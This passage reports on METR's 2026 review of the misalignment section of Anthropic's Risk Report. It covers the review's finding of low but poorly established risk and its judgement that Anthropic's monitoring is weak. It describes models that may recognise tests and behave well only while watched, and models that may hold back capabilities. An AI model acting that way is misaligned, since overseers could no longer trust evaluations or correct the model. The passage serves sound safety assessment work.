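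In October 2026, METR, which independently evaluates AI systems, examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its assessment methods would detect a higher risk.

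The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version included examples missing from the public one, and these led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

A reassuring test result means little if the same result would be likely whether or not the model was misaligned. This could happen if the model recognises the test, because it can then behave well for as long as the test lasts. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic says its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect.

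Limited capabilities are easier to check than honesty, because people can often tell whether a model has completed a task. A failure is harder to interpret, since the model might be unable to do the task or holding back. Anthropic's case therefore includes a separate claim that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and the first limitation Anthropic lists is that those capabilities may be stronger than it believes. METR's reason for thinking the risk is low also becomes weaker as models improve, even if their honesty doesn't change.
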